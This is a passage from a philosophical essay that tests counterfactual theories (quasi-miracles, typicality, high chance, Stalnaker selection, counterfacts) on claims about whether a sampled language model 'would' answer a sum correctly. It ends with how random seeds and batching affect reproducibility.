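Hájek adds that the theory builds in the gambler's fallacy. His example is a coin for which 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle and 19 would not. The theory then implies that if the first 19 tosses landed heads, the 20th would land tails. Suppose that, for the toy model, ten wrong answers in a row are a quasi-miracle and nine are not. Then "if someone ran it once, it would answer correctly" is still false, but "if its first nine answers were wrong, its tenth would be right" is true, although the chance of a right answer is 0.9 in both cases.

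### Williams's typicality

Williams agrees that the appeal to quasi-miracles fails but thinks the idea behind it can be saved. He replaces remarkableness with typicality, which he identifies with randomness in the mathematical sense. Roughly, an outcome is typical if it has the simple properties it was very likely to have. For example, a long series of fair coin tosses will very probably contain about as many heads as tails, so a series of all heads is not typical. Only simple properties count because every series also has the extremely improbable property of being exactly that series.

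The truth condition is still Lewis's, but the priorities for judging which worlds are closest are new. First, the world as a whole should be typical given the actual chances. Perfect match with the actual world comes second, and avoiding small local atypicalities comes third.

This deals with the monkey, since it had a fair chance of typing a dissertation, and also with the trillion batches. If someone ran only one batch of ten, it would not be all wrong, because an all-wrong batch would be atypical of the model's chances. But if someone ran a trillion batches, it would be false to say of any particular batch that it would not be all wrong. A typical trillion contains about a hundred all-wrong batches, and any given batch might be among them. The first claim is true and the second is false, so nothing absurd follows from combining them.

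Williams raises a further difficulty, which he calls the problem of lucky runs. Suppose the actual world contains so many coin tosses that long streaks of heads are bound to turn up somewhere. If someone had tossed one more series and got such a streak, the world would be no less typical than if the streak had turned up elsewhere. Even a very safe "would" claim is then false. Popular software is in roughly this position. If people ran the toy model a trillion times at temperature 0.1, it would typically give about 290 wrong answers, and the typicality of the whole doesn't rule out a wrong answer on one further run. Williams's solution is to count an atypical event more heavily when it happens at the place the speaker is talking about. This keeps "it would answer correctly" true at temperature 0.1, but makes closeness depend partly on the conversation.

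The most rigorous definition of randomness Williams cites works for infinite series but counts every finite series as random. He relies instead on the plausible thought that finite series can be disordered too, even if nobody has a definition for them. But an evaluator would need such a definition, because every test of a model consists of finitely many runs.

Hájek objects that this theory makes it true by definition that if someone tossed a coin many times, the result would be typical. He thinks it might not be, and that a definition of "would" shouldn't settle the matter. He also divides the universe into small regions and argues that, for each region, the theory implies that nothing atypical would happen there. By agglomeration, nothing atypical would happen anywhere. This second argument looks weaker, because Williams ranks the typicality of the whole above that of the parts. A huge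 world without a single local oddity would be atypical as a whole, so Williams can deny that every region would be free of oddities. The first objection is harder to answer because it only requires that the unlikely series might occur.

For the toy model at temperature 1, the result is the same as with quasi-miracles. A typical set of runs includes about one failure in ten, so a failure on this run would not be atypical, and "it would answer correctly" is false. But typicality can support claims about totals. If someone gave the model 1,000 sums, each with an independent 0.9 chance of a right answer, the chance of fewer than 800 right answers would be less than 1 in 10¹⁹. Such a result would be highly atypical, so it is true that the model would get at least 800 right. An evaluator who accepts the theory can use this reasoning to support a report that a model "would reliably succeed" over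 many questions.

### The Doomsday machine

Hájek's Doomsday machine is an objection to evaluating counterfactuals by similarity between worlds. The machine is connected to a coin that nobody ever tosses, and it destroys the world if the coin lands tails but does nothing if it lands heads. A world where life goes on as usual is surely more like ours than a ruined one, so the most similar worlds where someone tosses the coin are worlds where it lands heads. The similarity account therefore implies that the coin would land heads, however low its chance of doing so.

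Suppose we connect the machine to the toy model so that it goes off if the model answers 57, and nobody runs the model. The most similar worlds in which somebody does run it are worlds where it answers 47, so it "would" get the sum wrong, despite its 0.9 chance of getting it right. If someone rewires the machine to go off at 47, the model "would" get the sum right, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

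Lewis can reply that he gives approximate similarity "little or no" weight. Hájek answers that it must be none, because if the business-as-usual world gets even slightly more credit for similarity than the ruined one, it is closer, and that settles the conditional. But giving approximate similarity no weight means treating a world almost exactly like ours as no more similar to ours than one in ruins. This abandons the ordinary notion of similarity, which was what made it natural to put freak events in distant worlds.

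Hájek turns the example into a general method. His opponent first states an ordering of worlds, and he then sets up a chancy device so that one outcome leads to whatever the ordering ranks as closer. An opponent can avoid this by comparing worlds only up to the moment the coin is tossed, but then the ordering can't determine what happens next. An opponent can also treat "closeness" as a technical term for whatever ordering gives the right verdicts, but then can't use that ordering as evidence that the verdicts are right.

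The recipe is convincing against any everyday notion of similarity. It is less decisive against Lewis's list, because Lewis can give the last item zero weight. Hájek's later paper argues more generally that any theory that considers only the top-ranked worlds, however it ranks them, will sometimes leave out an outcome that has a real chance of happening. People who want to leave out freak outcomes will not see this as a defect, but he thinks everyone should agree that an outcome with a chance of ½ can't be left out. An ordering that always kept such outcomes would already depend largely on chances.

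### Leitgeb's very high chance

In *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* (2012), Hannes Leitgeb proposes that A □→ C is true if and only if the chance of C given A is very high. "If the match were struck, it would light" can then be true even if there is a small chance that the match would fail. Exceptions don't make a counterfactual false as long as their total chance is small, however remarkable they are. Connecting the Doomsday machine to a coin doesn't change the coin's chances, so it doesn't affect which counterfactuals about how the coin would land are true.

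*A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B* (2012) gives three readings of "very high": exactly 1, close to 1 with "close" left vague, or at least 1 − α for some fixed α no greater than ½. Leitgeb uses the term "approximate truth" for the third. The readings differ over agglomeration, which Hájek used to argue that no threshold below 1 is adequate.

If "would succeed" requires a chance of exactly 1, agglomeration holds, and the condition is nearly the one Hájek defends. The claim that the toy model would succeed is then false at temperature 1 and at every other positive temperature.

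With any fixed α above zero, agglomeration fails. If n claims each have a chance of at least 1 − α, their conjunction is guaranteed only a chance of at least 1 − nα. With α at 0.1, that lower bound is 0.8 for two claims and zero for ten. If α is as high as ½, it is approximately true both that a fair coin would land heads and that it would land tails.

The vague reading is the most interesting because it is meant to tolerate exceptions while still making "would" claims plainly true. Leitgeb says that his truth conditions have the same basic logic as Lewis's, a system called V, which includes agglomeration. It is hard to see how the vague reading can keep agglomeration over long chains. At temperature 0.1, the toy model's chance of success is surely close to 1, so run 1 would succeed, run 2 would succeed, and so on. Agglomerating 10 billion of these claims gives the conclusion that all the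 runs would succeed, even though the chance of that is only about 0.06. No single step takes the chance from "close to 1" to "not close", just as removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, but the whole chain does.

Leitgeb's condition differs from Lewis's in another way that matters for capability claims. For Lewis, every world is closer to itself than any other world is. So if someone actually runs a model and it succeeds, it is true that it would succeed if someone ran it. This holds even when UNIFORM, the imaginary system that draws every token at random, happens to type a correct proof. Leitgeb drops this rule, so a fluke no longer makes "would succeed" true. He also drops the rule that an actual failure makes it false. If someone runs the toy model at temperature 0.1 and it answers 47, it can still be true that it would answer 57 if someone ran it.

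That seems a sensible way to talk about ability, since one slip doesn't show that someone lacks a skill. But it means that "if someone ran it, it would answer 57" and "someone ran it" no longer guarantee that it answered 57. Leitgeb admits that this is a lot to give up, and he offers an optional fix that requires every world to give itself a positive chance. On the strict reading, the actual world then can't be an exception to a true counterfactual.

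He concludes that most everyday counterfactuals are not false, at least for anyone who is satisfied with approximate truth. This brings him close to Hájek, who also thinks that many of them are approximately true and that people are often right to assert them. They disagree mainly about whether to call a sentence false when its chance is 0.9999999997. This disagreement matters little for the toy model at temperature 1, because a chance of 0.9 is close to 1 only by a very relaxed standard. A reader told that a claim about the model is "approximately true" will want to know how close to true it is.

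### Leaving possibilities out of the conversation

A contextualist about counterfactuals holds that the truth of a "would" sentence depends on which possibilities the speakers take seriously. In ordinary talk, "if I jumped, I would come down" is true because nobody is considering the remote possibility of a quantum event that keeps me in the air. If a physicist raises that possibility, the context changes and the same sentence becomes false. On this view, the sentence was still true when the first speaker said it, and most everyday counterfactuals are true because most conversations are ordinary.

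Hájek compares this with a host who says "all the beer is in the fridge", meaning the beer for the party. If the talk later turns to all the beer in the world, he can't repeat the sentence, but he can insist that what he said earlier was true. He can also say what he meant, such as "all the beer we bought this afternoon". Hájek thinks speakers treat counterfactuals differently. Someone who said that she would come down, and who then learns about quantum tunnelling, feels pressure to take her words back. She regards the new conversation as better informed, and she can't easily list everything she was leaving out. The chance of tunnelling also existed before anyone thought about it.

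He also worries about theories that rely on many counterfactuals, such as accounts of causation that use long chains of them, because there may be no single context in which every link is true. And he complains that contextualists rarely explain how conversational context determines which possibilities are relevant, which lets them avoid counterexamples by predicting very little.

The point about retraction rests on Hájek's intuition about what speakers would say, and speakers may well vary. But it seems right for AI models. If a salesman says a system would get a sum right, and the customer learns that it fails one time in ten, the salesman will probably say "well, usually". It would be strange for him to insist that his first statement was true because nobody had mentioned failures yet.

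An evaluator can exclude some failures by stating explicit conditions, such as "assuming the hardware works" or "assuming the connection doesn't drop", as the host could about the beer. She can't do the same with the random draw, because "assuming it doesn't draw a wrong answer" would make the claim trivial. Failures are also under discussion in any report on how often a model succeeds. So even if contextualism is true, "it would succeed" is false in the contexts where evaluators would most like to use it.

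### Why "would fail" does better than "would succeed"

The table gives the verdicts for a single run. "UNIFORM" here has about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of producing one particular ten-token answer.

| Claim | Chance that it comes true | Quasi-miracles | Typicality | Chance close to 1 | Chance exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, temperature 1, would succeed | 0.9 | False | False | False, unless the standard is lax | False |
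| Toy model, scores swapped, temperature 1, would fail | 0.9 | False | False | False, unless the standard is lax | False |
| Toy model, temperature 0.1, would succeed | 0.9999999997 | Unclear | True | True | False |
| UNIFORM would fail | almost 1 | True | Probably true | True | False |

The first two theories can ignore only freak failures, and most failures of language models aren't freak events. A model that gets one sum in ten wrong is behaving normally when it does so. So is a model that fails a long task on which each step is nearly certain to succeed but the chance of completing the whole task is 0.37. Both theories therefore make "would succeed" false for nearly any model that makes mistakes often enough for an evaluator to notice them.

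A long correct answer from UNIFORM, however, would be a clear case of chance outcomes seeming to conspire, because the system picks every token blindly and would still have produced meaningful text. So the theories make "it would fail" true, whereas Hájek has to call it false. This is an advantage, since it separates a system with no ability from one that is merely unreliable. But the theories don't separate a success chance of 0.9 from one of 0.1, because neither success nor failure would be remarkable in either case.

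Lewis's theory does favour some of UNIFORM's possible outputs over others. Suppose that two ten-token answers are correct. UNIFORM is then twice as likely to type a correct answer as to type a particular string of gibberish, yet on Lewis's theory it might type the gibberish but would not type a correct answer. Hawthorne raised this problem with coins. Williams replies that one can consistently rule out the more probable of two outcomes. If someone is about to throw two dice and will in fact get a double one, then that is what they would get if they threw, though the chance of something else is 35 in 36. This refutes the general rule behind the objection, but it doesn't do much to explain why UNIFORM's gibberish should be a closer possibility than its correct answers when nobody runs it.

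For typicality, it is unclear whether "being a correct answer" is a simple property. Williams suggests stating simple properties in the vocabulary of basic physics, and it is hard to say in those terms what makes a proof correct. A long English proof would still stand out from random tokens because it repeats common words and follows grammatical patterns, but a correct answer of one or two tokens would not. The theory may therefore leave cases with short answers undecided.

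A claim that a model "would fail" also holds only for a stated number of runs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing any given one-token answer. Even if a correct answer on a single run counted as atypical, a million runs would typically include about twenty correct answers. Similarly, if a model gives out dangerous instructions once in a billion requests, it may be true that it would refuse if one person asked, but false that it would always refuse if everyone did.

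## Is there a fact about how a run that never happened would have gone?

An evaluator ran the toy model ten times on 23 + 34 at temperature 1, with a fresh draw each time. She could have made an eleventh run at noon but didn't. Would the model have answered 57?

Under Lewis's rule and its repairs, the truth of "it would have answered 57" depends on all the closest worlds, which is why the claim is false at temperature 1. Stalnaker's theory uses only one world. In any single world where the evaluator makes the run, the random number generator supplies one number and the model gives one answer. So the claim can be true even though the model could have failed.

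### Stalnaker's single world

Stalnaker uses a selection function, which takes the "if" part A of a counterfactual A □→ C and returns exactly one closest world where A is true. If A is already true in the actual world, the function returns the actual world. A □→ C is true if C is true in the selected world. Lewis allowed ties for the closest world, and called the claim that there is exactly one "Stalnaker's assumption".

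Conditional excluded middle follows, because in the selected world the model either answers 57 or doesn't, so either "it would have answered 57" or "it would not have answered 57" is true. Lewis rejected the principle, using the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi as his test case. On his theory, it is false that if they had been compatriots they would both have been French, and also false that they would not both have been French. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, notes that Lewis himself admitted this sounds like a contradiction.

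The principle also fits how people reason. "None of these models would pass if someone tested it" seems to imply "each of these models would fail if someone tested it". On Lewis's theory this inference is invalid, because if a model might pass and might fail, "it would pass" and "it would fail" are both false. The principle fits how people assign confidence too. It seems natural to be 90 per cent confident that the eleventh run would have given 57 and 10 per cent confident that it would have given 47, as if exactly one of these were true. If Hájek is right, both are false and we should have no confidence in either.

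But no single world seems to be the closest. A world where the generator supplies 0.42 at noon looks exactly as close as one where it supplies 0.95. Stalnaker treats the tie as a kind of indeterminacy in language, because many selection functions fit the way we use "would". A counterfactual is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. Philosophers use the same technique, called supervaluation, for vague words like "tall".

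"It would have answered 57" is then indeterminate. "Either it would have answered 57 or it would have answered 47" is true, because every selection function makes one alternative or the other true. The evaluator can assert the whole sentence but neither alternative on its own. Hájek's argument from "might" requires the "would" claim to be false, not just indeterminate.

Supervaluation also does not reflect how likely success was. If we swapped the model's scores so that 57 had a chance of only 0.1, "it would have answered 57" would still be indeterminate.

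### Primitive facts about runs nobody made

Stefánsson thinks there is a fact about which way the eleventh run would have gone. He calls such facts counterfacts. They are primitive, meaning that facts about what actually happens neither constitute nor explain them.

His semantics represents a possibility as a pair of worlds, one for what happens and one for what would happen under a given supposition. Suppose a colleague thinks it's equally likely that the evaluator made the noon run and that she didn't. His confidence should be spread like this:

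| What actually happens | If she made the run, it would answer 57 | If she made the run, it would answer 47 |
|---|---|---|
| She makes the run and it answers 57 | 0.45 | 0 |
| She makes the run and it answers 47 | 0 | 0.05 |
| She doesn't make the run | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A claim about what happens corresponds to one or more rows, and a counterfactual to a column. The zeros come from an optional rule, called centring, that if the run takes place, what would happen is what does happen. The columns add up to 0.9 and 0.1. The two possibilities in the bottom row agree on everything that ever happens and differ only in what the model would have answered.

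Lewis held that no such difference is possible, because everything true depends on the pattern of particular events. Stefánsson gives up this thesis, known as Humean supervenience. He points out that many philosophers think quantum mechanics already conflicts with it, though he grants that this is disputed. He compares our lack of evidence about an untossed coin to our lack of evidence about whether we are brains in vats. No observation could settle that question, but nearly everyone agrees that it has a right answer.

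He also has to explain why "it might have answered 47" seems to contradict "it would have answered 57". He takes "might" to mean that the ordinary facts don't rule out an answer of 47. That is true even if the counterfact is that the model would have answered 57. On his account, as on DeRose's, the two sentences are consistent but nobody can properly assert both.

If counterfacts are unobservable, it may seem that nobody could have evidence about them. Stefánsson links them to chance through a principle named after the philosopher Brian Skyrms:

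Cr(A □→ C) = Σᵢ Cr(CHᵢ) · Chᵢ(C | A)

Cr is a person's confidence, and each CHᵢ is a hypothesis about what the chances are. Chᵢ(C | A) is the chance of C given A if CHᵢ is true. Suppose the evaluator has lost her notes and thinks the temperature was equally likely to have been 1, which gives a 0.9 chance of success, or 2, which gives a 0.75 chance. Her confidence that the eleventh run would have succeeded should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825. Watching more runs gives her evidence about the chances, and therefore about the run she never made.

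The principle linking counterfacts to chances is useful, but it looks fragile. If a counterfact doesn't depend on anything that happens, it is hard to see why it should line up with the chances. Stefánsson derives the principle from an assumption about rational confidence under a supposition, concedes that this may not satisfy everyone, and adds that chances would probably have to be primitive too. He also accepts that there is a single fact about how a plate would have been dropped. For the eleventh run, that would include which seed the generator would have started from.

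Hájek replied in *Contra counterfactism* (2020), which attacks the view that for any "if" clause, there is one complete way the world would have been had the clause been true. In his example, this view implies that there is an exact number of heads that would come up if someone tossed a coin 1,000 times. Likewise, there would be an exact number of right answers, perhaps 903, that the toy model would have given in 1,000 runs that nobody made. For every question that nobody asked a large language model, there would be an exact wording, down to the last comma, of the answer it would have given.

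Hájek objects to this vast stock of extra facts. He also says the view leads to a worse scepticism about counterfactuals than his own, presumably because facts so cut off from everything else would be very hard to know. His underlying complaint is that "nothing counterfactually determines" how a chancy process would have turned out. Stefánsson can only answer that the counterfact determines it. They mainly disagree about whether this answer is an explanation or just a name for what needs explaining, and it is hard to see what evidence could move either side.

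Kocurek quotes that complaint in *Does Chance Undermine Would?* and responds to it differently. Nothing determines how tomorrow's coin toss will land either, yet few people conclude that every prediction about it is false.

### Kocurek's dilemma

Hájek's argument from "might", which Kocurek states with "could", relies mainly on two principles. The first, *Chance ensures could*, is that if C would have some chance were A the case, then C could happen if A were the case. The second, *Clash*, is that "it would answer 57" and "it could fail to answer 57" are never both true. Together they imply that any chance of failure makes "would succeed" false. Kocurek argues that the two principles create problems for everyone, whatever they think about ordinary counterfactuals.

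His dilemma concerns a sentence that someone might say just before a run: "The model will answer 57, and there's a chance that it won't." If this sentence can be true, we can use it as the "if" part of a counterfactual.

1. If the model were going to answer 57 and there were a chance that it wouldn't, it would answer 57. (This only repeats part of the "if".)
2. For the same reason, there would be a chance that it wouldn't answer 57.
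3. By chance ensures could, it could fail to answer 57.
4. By clash, lines 1 and 3 can't both be true.

Suppose the sentence "The model will answer 57, but there is a chance it will answer 47" can't be true. Then whenever the model will answer 57, there is no chance that it will answer 47.

1. If the evaluator ran the model, there would be a chance of 57 and a chance of 47.
2. By chance ensures could, it could answer 57.
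3. Answering 57 now implies that there is no chance of 47. So if she ran the model, there could be no chance of 47.
4. By clash, line 3 contradicts the chance of 47 in line 1.

Then nothing can have a chance of going either way. This would be especially damaging for Hájek, because he wants evaluators to replace "it would succeed" with something like "it would have a 0.9 chance of success".

The reasoning's extra assumptions are modest. One is that if A and B were both true, A would be true. Another is that if something could happen, whatever follows from it could happen too.

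Kocurek avoids the problem by distinguishing truth from settled truth, which is truth with chance 1. Before a run, "it will answer 57, and there's a chance that it won't" may well be true, since the model usually answers 57. But the whole claim can't be settled. An argument can therefore be good in two ways, by never leading from truths to a falsehood or by never leading from settled truths to something unsettled.

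Clash fails if it concerns only truth. "It would have answered 57" and "it could have answered 47" may both be true, just as "it will answer 57" and "it could answer 47" may both be true before an actual run. Clash holds if it concerns settled truth, but then the argument from chance fails at its last step. "It would have answered 57" and "there would have been a chance of 47" can't both be settled, and the second is settled, so the first isn't. It doesn't follow that the first is false. Before an actual run, it is likewise settled that 47 has a chance, and nobody infers that the model won't answer 57.

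Kocurek constructs a version of Hájek's view, which treats a plain "would" as containing a hidden "with chance 1", and shows that it also avoids the dilemma. But it gives odd results about confidence. Suppose someone had run the toy model 20 more times. The chance of 20 wrong answers is 1 in 10²⁰, so we should be almost certain that the model would have answered 57 at least once. We should also be certain that it would *not* have had a chance of exactly 1 of doing so. If "would have" meant "would have had a chance of 1", we couldn't rationally be almost certain of the first claim while being certain that the second is false.

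Combined claims cause the same trouble. Take two separate runs that nobody made. The chance that the first would have succeeded and the second would have succeeded is intuitively 0.81. The chance that each would have had a chance of exactly 1 is zero. (Kocurek uses fair coins, crediting the first problem to the philosopher Sarah Moss. He also accepts her point that stressing the word, as in "it *would* have answered 57", brings out a stricter reading on which low confidence seems right.)

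On Kocurek's own theory, as on Stalnaker's, each world has one closest world where the evaluator makes the run. The chance that "it would have answered 57" is true is the total chance of the worlds for which the model answers 57 in that closest world. For the eleventh run this chance is 0.9, and the right confidence is also 0.9.

### What the formal theory leaves out

Schwarz, whose repair of Hájek's premise uses the actual chance of failure given a run, isn't persuaded that such an elaborate account is needed. He takes the dilemma to show that "there would be a chance of 47" is compatible with "it would answer 57". He still finds the idea that chance undermines "would" appealing, and thinks the repaired premise captures it. He also explains more simply why it sounds odd to say "it will answer 57, and there's a chance that it won't". Someone who knows about the chance normally can't know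 that the model will answer 57, so she can't properly assert both. The past-tense version, "it answered 57, and there was a chance that it wouldn't", sounds fine.

In the comments under Schwarz's post, evidently from November 2024, Kocurek replies that his diagnosis also applies to the repaired argument. The conclusion would still be that "would" is unsettled, and the step to "false" would still fail. That seems right if one accepts Kocurek's two standards for a good argument. But Schwarz's main complaint is that Kocurek's theory doesn't explain what in the world makes one outcome the one that would have happened. The theory assumes that every supposition has a unique closest world, which Schwarz takes to be an assumption of counterfacts. Kocurek denies this, saying that he is "not a fan of counterfacts" and that his theory is merely compatible with them.

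The theory shows how "it would have answered 57" could be true even though the model had a chance of answering 47, but it doesn't show that anything makes the claim true. Someone can therefore accept its logic and still doubt that there are facts about runs that never happened.

### Predictions and the next run

Hájek has pointed out a limit to Kocurek's comparison with predictions. A prediction has a "moment of reckoning" when events settle whether it was true. If the evaluator predicts that the one o'clock run will succeed, she knows by a minute past one whether she was right. There is no such moment for a claim about how the noon run would have gone, and running the model at one o'clock wouldn't provide one, because that draw doesn't reveal what the noon draw would have been.

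Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, argues that Hájek can't so easily keep the problem from spreading to predictions. He claims that if any chance of failure makes "would" false, we can know very little about the future, even when an outcome is all but certain. The toy model at temperature 0.1 is such a case, with a 0.9999999997 chance of success.

Suppose the evaluator will run it shortly on one of two computers, A or B, and doesn't yet know which. It seems that she knows it will answer 57. Boylan's reasoning then goes as follows:

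1. If she knows that it will answer 57, she also knows the weaker claim that either she won't use computer A or it will answer 57.
2. Someone who knows that "either not A or C", and for whom A is still open, knows that if A, then C. (If you know that a card is a club or a heart, and it may not be a club, you know that if it isn't a club, it's a heart.) So she knows that if she uses computer A, it will answer 57.
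3. But if she uses computer A, there's a chance that it will answer 47. If chance undermines "would", it should undermine "will" after an "if" as well, because "if she uses A it will answer 57, but if she uses A there's a chance it won't" sounds just as bad as the "would" version.
4. So the conditional in line 2 is false, and nobody can know something false. She didn't know that the model would answer 57 after all.

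Hájek could accept the argument about "would" and reject it for "will". Boylan thinks this is unstable, because the evidence is the same in both cases. He also gives two arguments that start from "would", one of which closely fits the eleventh run. Before noon, someone may know that if the evaluator runs the model at noon, it will answer 57. When noon passes without a run, she seems to know that if the evaluator had run it, it would have answered 57. If the second claim is false, it is hard to see how she could have known the first.

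This step has exceptions, as Boylan admits. Suppose you know that either the butler or the gardener is out to murder the Count, and that they aren't working together. You then know that if the butler doesn't try, the gardener will. But if the butler does try, you shouldn't conclude that the gardener would have tried otherwise. Boylan limits the step to cases where the knowledge rests on more than evidence about who the culprit is. Knowledge of the model's chances qualifies.

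The moment of reckoning explains how "the next run will succeed" can become true, but that doesn't answer Boylan's argument. He argues that on Hájek's view nobody could know such predictions in advance, not that they are false. Hájek could accept this and say that people know only that success is very likely. Boylan thinks that would rule out too much ordinary knowledge, since plates, commutes and almost everything else about the future are slightly chancy. But Hájek's reply rules out no knowledge we would claim about a model sampled at temperature 1, because no one would claim to *know* that a run with a 0.9 chance of success will succeed.

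Boylan's preferred account is close to Stefánsson's. He recommends a version of Stalnaker's theory, due to others, in which each world's closest world is selected at random. If the model has a 0.9 chance of success, there is a 0.9 chance that the selected world is one where it answers 57. On this account, chancy counterfactuals can be true, and people in ordinary conversations can know the nearly certain ones. Mentioning the remote chance of failure raises the standard for knowledge, so the speaker no longer counts as knowing.

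### What the evaluator can say about the eleventh run

The table applies these views to the run at noon, with the toy model at temperature 1.

| View | "It would have answered 57" | "It would have answered 57 or it would have answered 47" | Right confidence in the first claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hájek | False | False | 0 |
| Stalnaker, with ties | Indeterminate | True | Unclear |
| Kocurek | True or false, but not settled true | Settled true | 0.9 |
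| Stefánsson | True or false, as a primitive fact | True | 0.9 |
| Boylan, with random selection | True or false | True | 0.9 |

None of these views justifies her writing "it would have answered 57" in a report. The sentence is false on Hájek's view and not true on Stalnaker's. It may be true on the other three, but she cannot find out. Stefánsson requires speakers to know what they assert, and he holds that someone knows a counterfactual only if it is true and they have a justified confidence close to 1. A confidence of 0.9 surely falls short.

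She can say more when success is nearly certain. On Stefánsson's and Boylan's accounts, she can normally say that the toy model would get at least 800 of 1,000 separate sums right. She can also say that a single run at temperature 0.1 would succeed, at least until someone mentions the remote chance of failure. Kocurek's theory gives these claims a chance close to 1 but leaves open whether that is high enough for her to assert them.

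She could also write that she is 90 per cent confident that the eleventh run would have succeeded. This makes sense on the last three views in the table, and the reader learns what the model's record supports. On Hájek's view, though, she would be confident of something false.

However, whether such claims are true has little to do with how good a model is. Boylan accepts that a counterfactual can be true however low its chance. So it might be true that the model with swapped scores would have answered 57 if it had run at noon, despite having only a 0.1 chance of doing so. It might also be true that the original model would have answered 47. In that case the worse model "would have succeeded", but an evaluator who somehow learned both facts would still be wrong to recommend that model.

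## Fixing the random seed

The eleventh run is hard to judge because nobody has specified which number the generator would have supplied at noon. The evaluator can specify it by choosing the seed, replacing "if someone ran the toy model, it would answer 57" with "if someone ran the toy model with seed 42, it would answer 57". Every theory discussed so far should count the new sentence as true, as long as the same seed always gives the same answer.

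### What a seed settles

A pseudo-random generator stores a number, called its state, and applies a fixed rule to get the next state. The seed is the starting state. A tiny generator that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 99 could work like this:

new state = last two digits of (21 × old state + 7)

The draw is the new state divided by 100. With seed 42, the sum is 21 × 42 + 7 = 889, so the new state is 89 and the first draw is 0.89. The next sum is 21 × 89 + 7 = 1,876, which gives 0.76, and the draw after that is 0.03. The numbers look random, but anyone who starts from 42 gets the same numbers in the same order.

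At temperature 1 the toy model answers 57 when the draw is below 0.9, so it gets the sum right with seed 42 and wrong with seed 47, which gives a draw of 0.94. Each of the 100 seeds gives a different first draw, so 90 of them lead to the right answer and ten to the wrong one (4, 9, 23, 28, 47, 52, 66, 71, 85 and 90). Real generators have far more states but work the same way. A longer answer uses a new draw for each token, and the seed determines all of them.

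In every close world where someone runs the model with seed 42, the draw is 0.89, so we can evaluate "With seed 42 it would succeed" without a theory of quasi-miracles or counterfacts.

### Whether a seeded run is chancy

If the seed settles the answer, the toy model may not seem chancy at all, and the 0.9 might describe only the ignorance of someone who hasn't looked up the seed. Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, discusses the principle behind this thought, which she calls the Indeterminacy Criterion. Under this criterion, an event has a chance above zero only if it happens in some possible world with the same laws as ours and the same history so far, down to the last particle. Once that history includes a generator seeded with 42, an answer of 57 has chance 1 and 47 has chance 0.

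Emery rejects the criterion because of cases like ice in lukewarm water. In classical statistical mechanics, the laws are deterministic, so the exact positions and velocities of the particles determine whether the ice will melt. A few arrangements would instead produce more ice, with some boiling water at the bottom of the glass. Physicists explain why nobody ever sees this by saying that it is extremely unlikely. That probability explains a pattern that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Emery proposes that a probability is objective if it explains how often something happens, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

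She also argues that the criterion is unstable. Its supporters hold fixed every microscopic fact about the past but no facts about the future. Any reason to include every microscopic fact about the past seems to be a reason to include facts about the future too, and then every event would have a chance of 0 or 1.

On Emery's view, a chance is relative to a set of facts. Given the exact state of the particles, the chance that the ice will melt is 0 or 1, and given only what we can see of the glass, it is very close to 1. Similarly, the toy model's chance of success is 0.9 given the setup and 1 given the setup and seed 42. The 0.9 explains why an evaluator who runs the model 1,000 times with fresh seeds gets about 900 right answers. A list of her seeds would explain each of those answers, but not why a colleague with different seeds also gets about 900.

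The comparison is imperfect because an evaluator can usually record a seed, whereas nobody can measure every particle in a glass of water. The 0.9 is still correct, but she can choose which facts to hold fixed. Hájek's truth condition requires a chance of exactly 1, so "it would succeed" is false if she leaves the seed open and true if she names seed 42.

### Why the same seed can give a different answer

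Fixing the seed to reproduce an output assumes that the rest of the computation repeats exactly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the randomness of sampling, which a seed controls, from variation in the arithmetic, which it doesn't. This variation appears even at temperature 0, when tokens are not drawn at random.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

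*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the order in which GPUs, the chips that run the models, add numbers isn't the main reason results vary between runs. Many people blame this order because GPUs do many additions at once, and the total could vary if each chip added partial results in whatever order they finished. But repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, and computing a language model's scores normally involves no additions whose order depends on which part finishes first.

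The post attributes the variation to batching instead. Servers process several people's requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up each sum. Dividing a sum differently changes the rounding, which slightly changes the scores. The server is deterministic in that an identical set of requests would produce identical outputs. But a single user can't see or control how many other people are using it, so the results vary unpredictably from her perspective.

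Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model. It asked the model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight. When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

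Making the output repeatable slowed the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Rounding changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied at temperature 0, or when a seeded draw at temperature 1 lands very near the boundary between two tokens. The toy model with seed 42 is safe because its draw of 0.89 is 0.01 away from the boundary, much more than a rounding error. Longer answers are more likely to change. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, a 1,000-token answer would change about one time in ten, and every token after the first change would be generated from different preceding text. A changed answer can still be correct, as both versions of the answer about Feynman's birthplace are.

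*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the variation as a shift in the model's token probabilities, and notes that this could also affect performance above temperature 0. If so, the setup defined earlier doesn't quite fix the success chance p, which depends slightly on how busy the server is. For most purposes this surely matters much less than the sampling.

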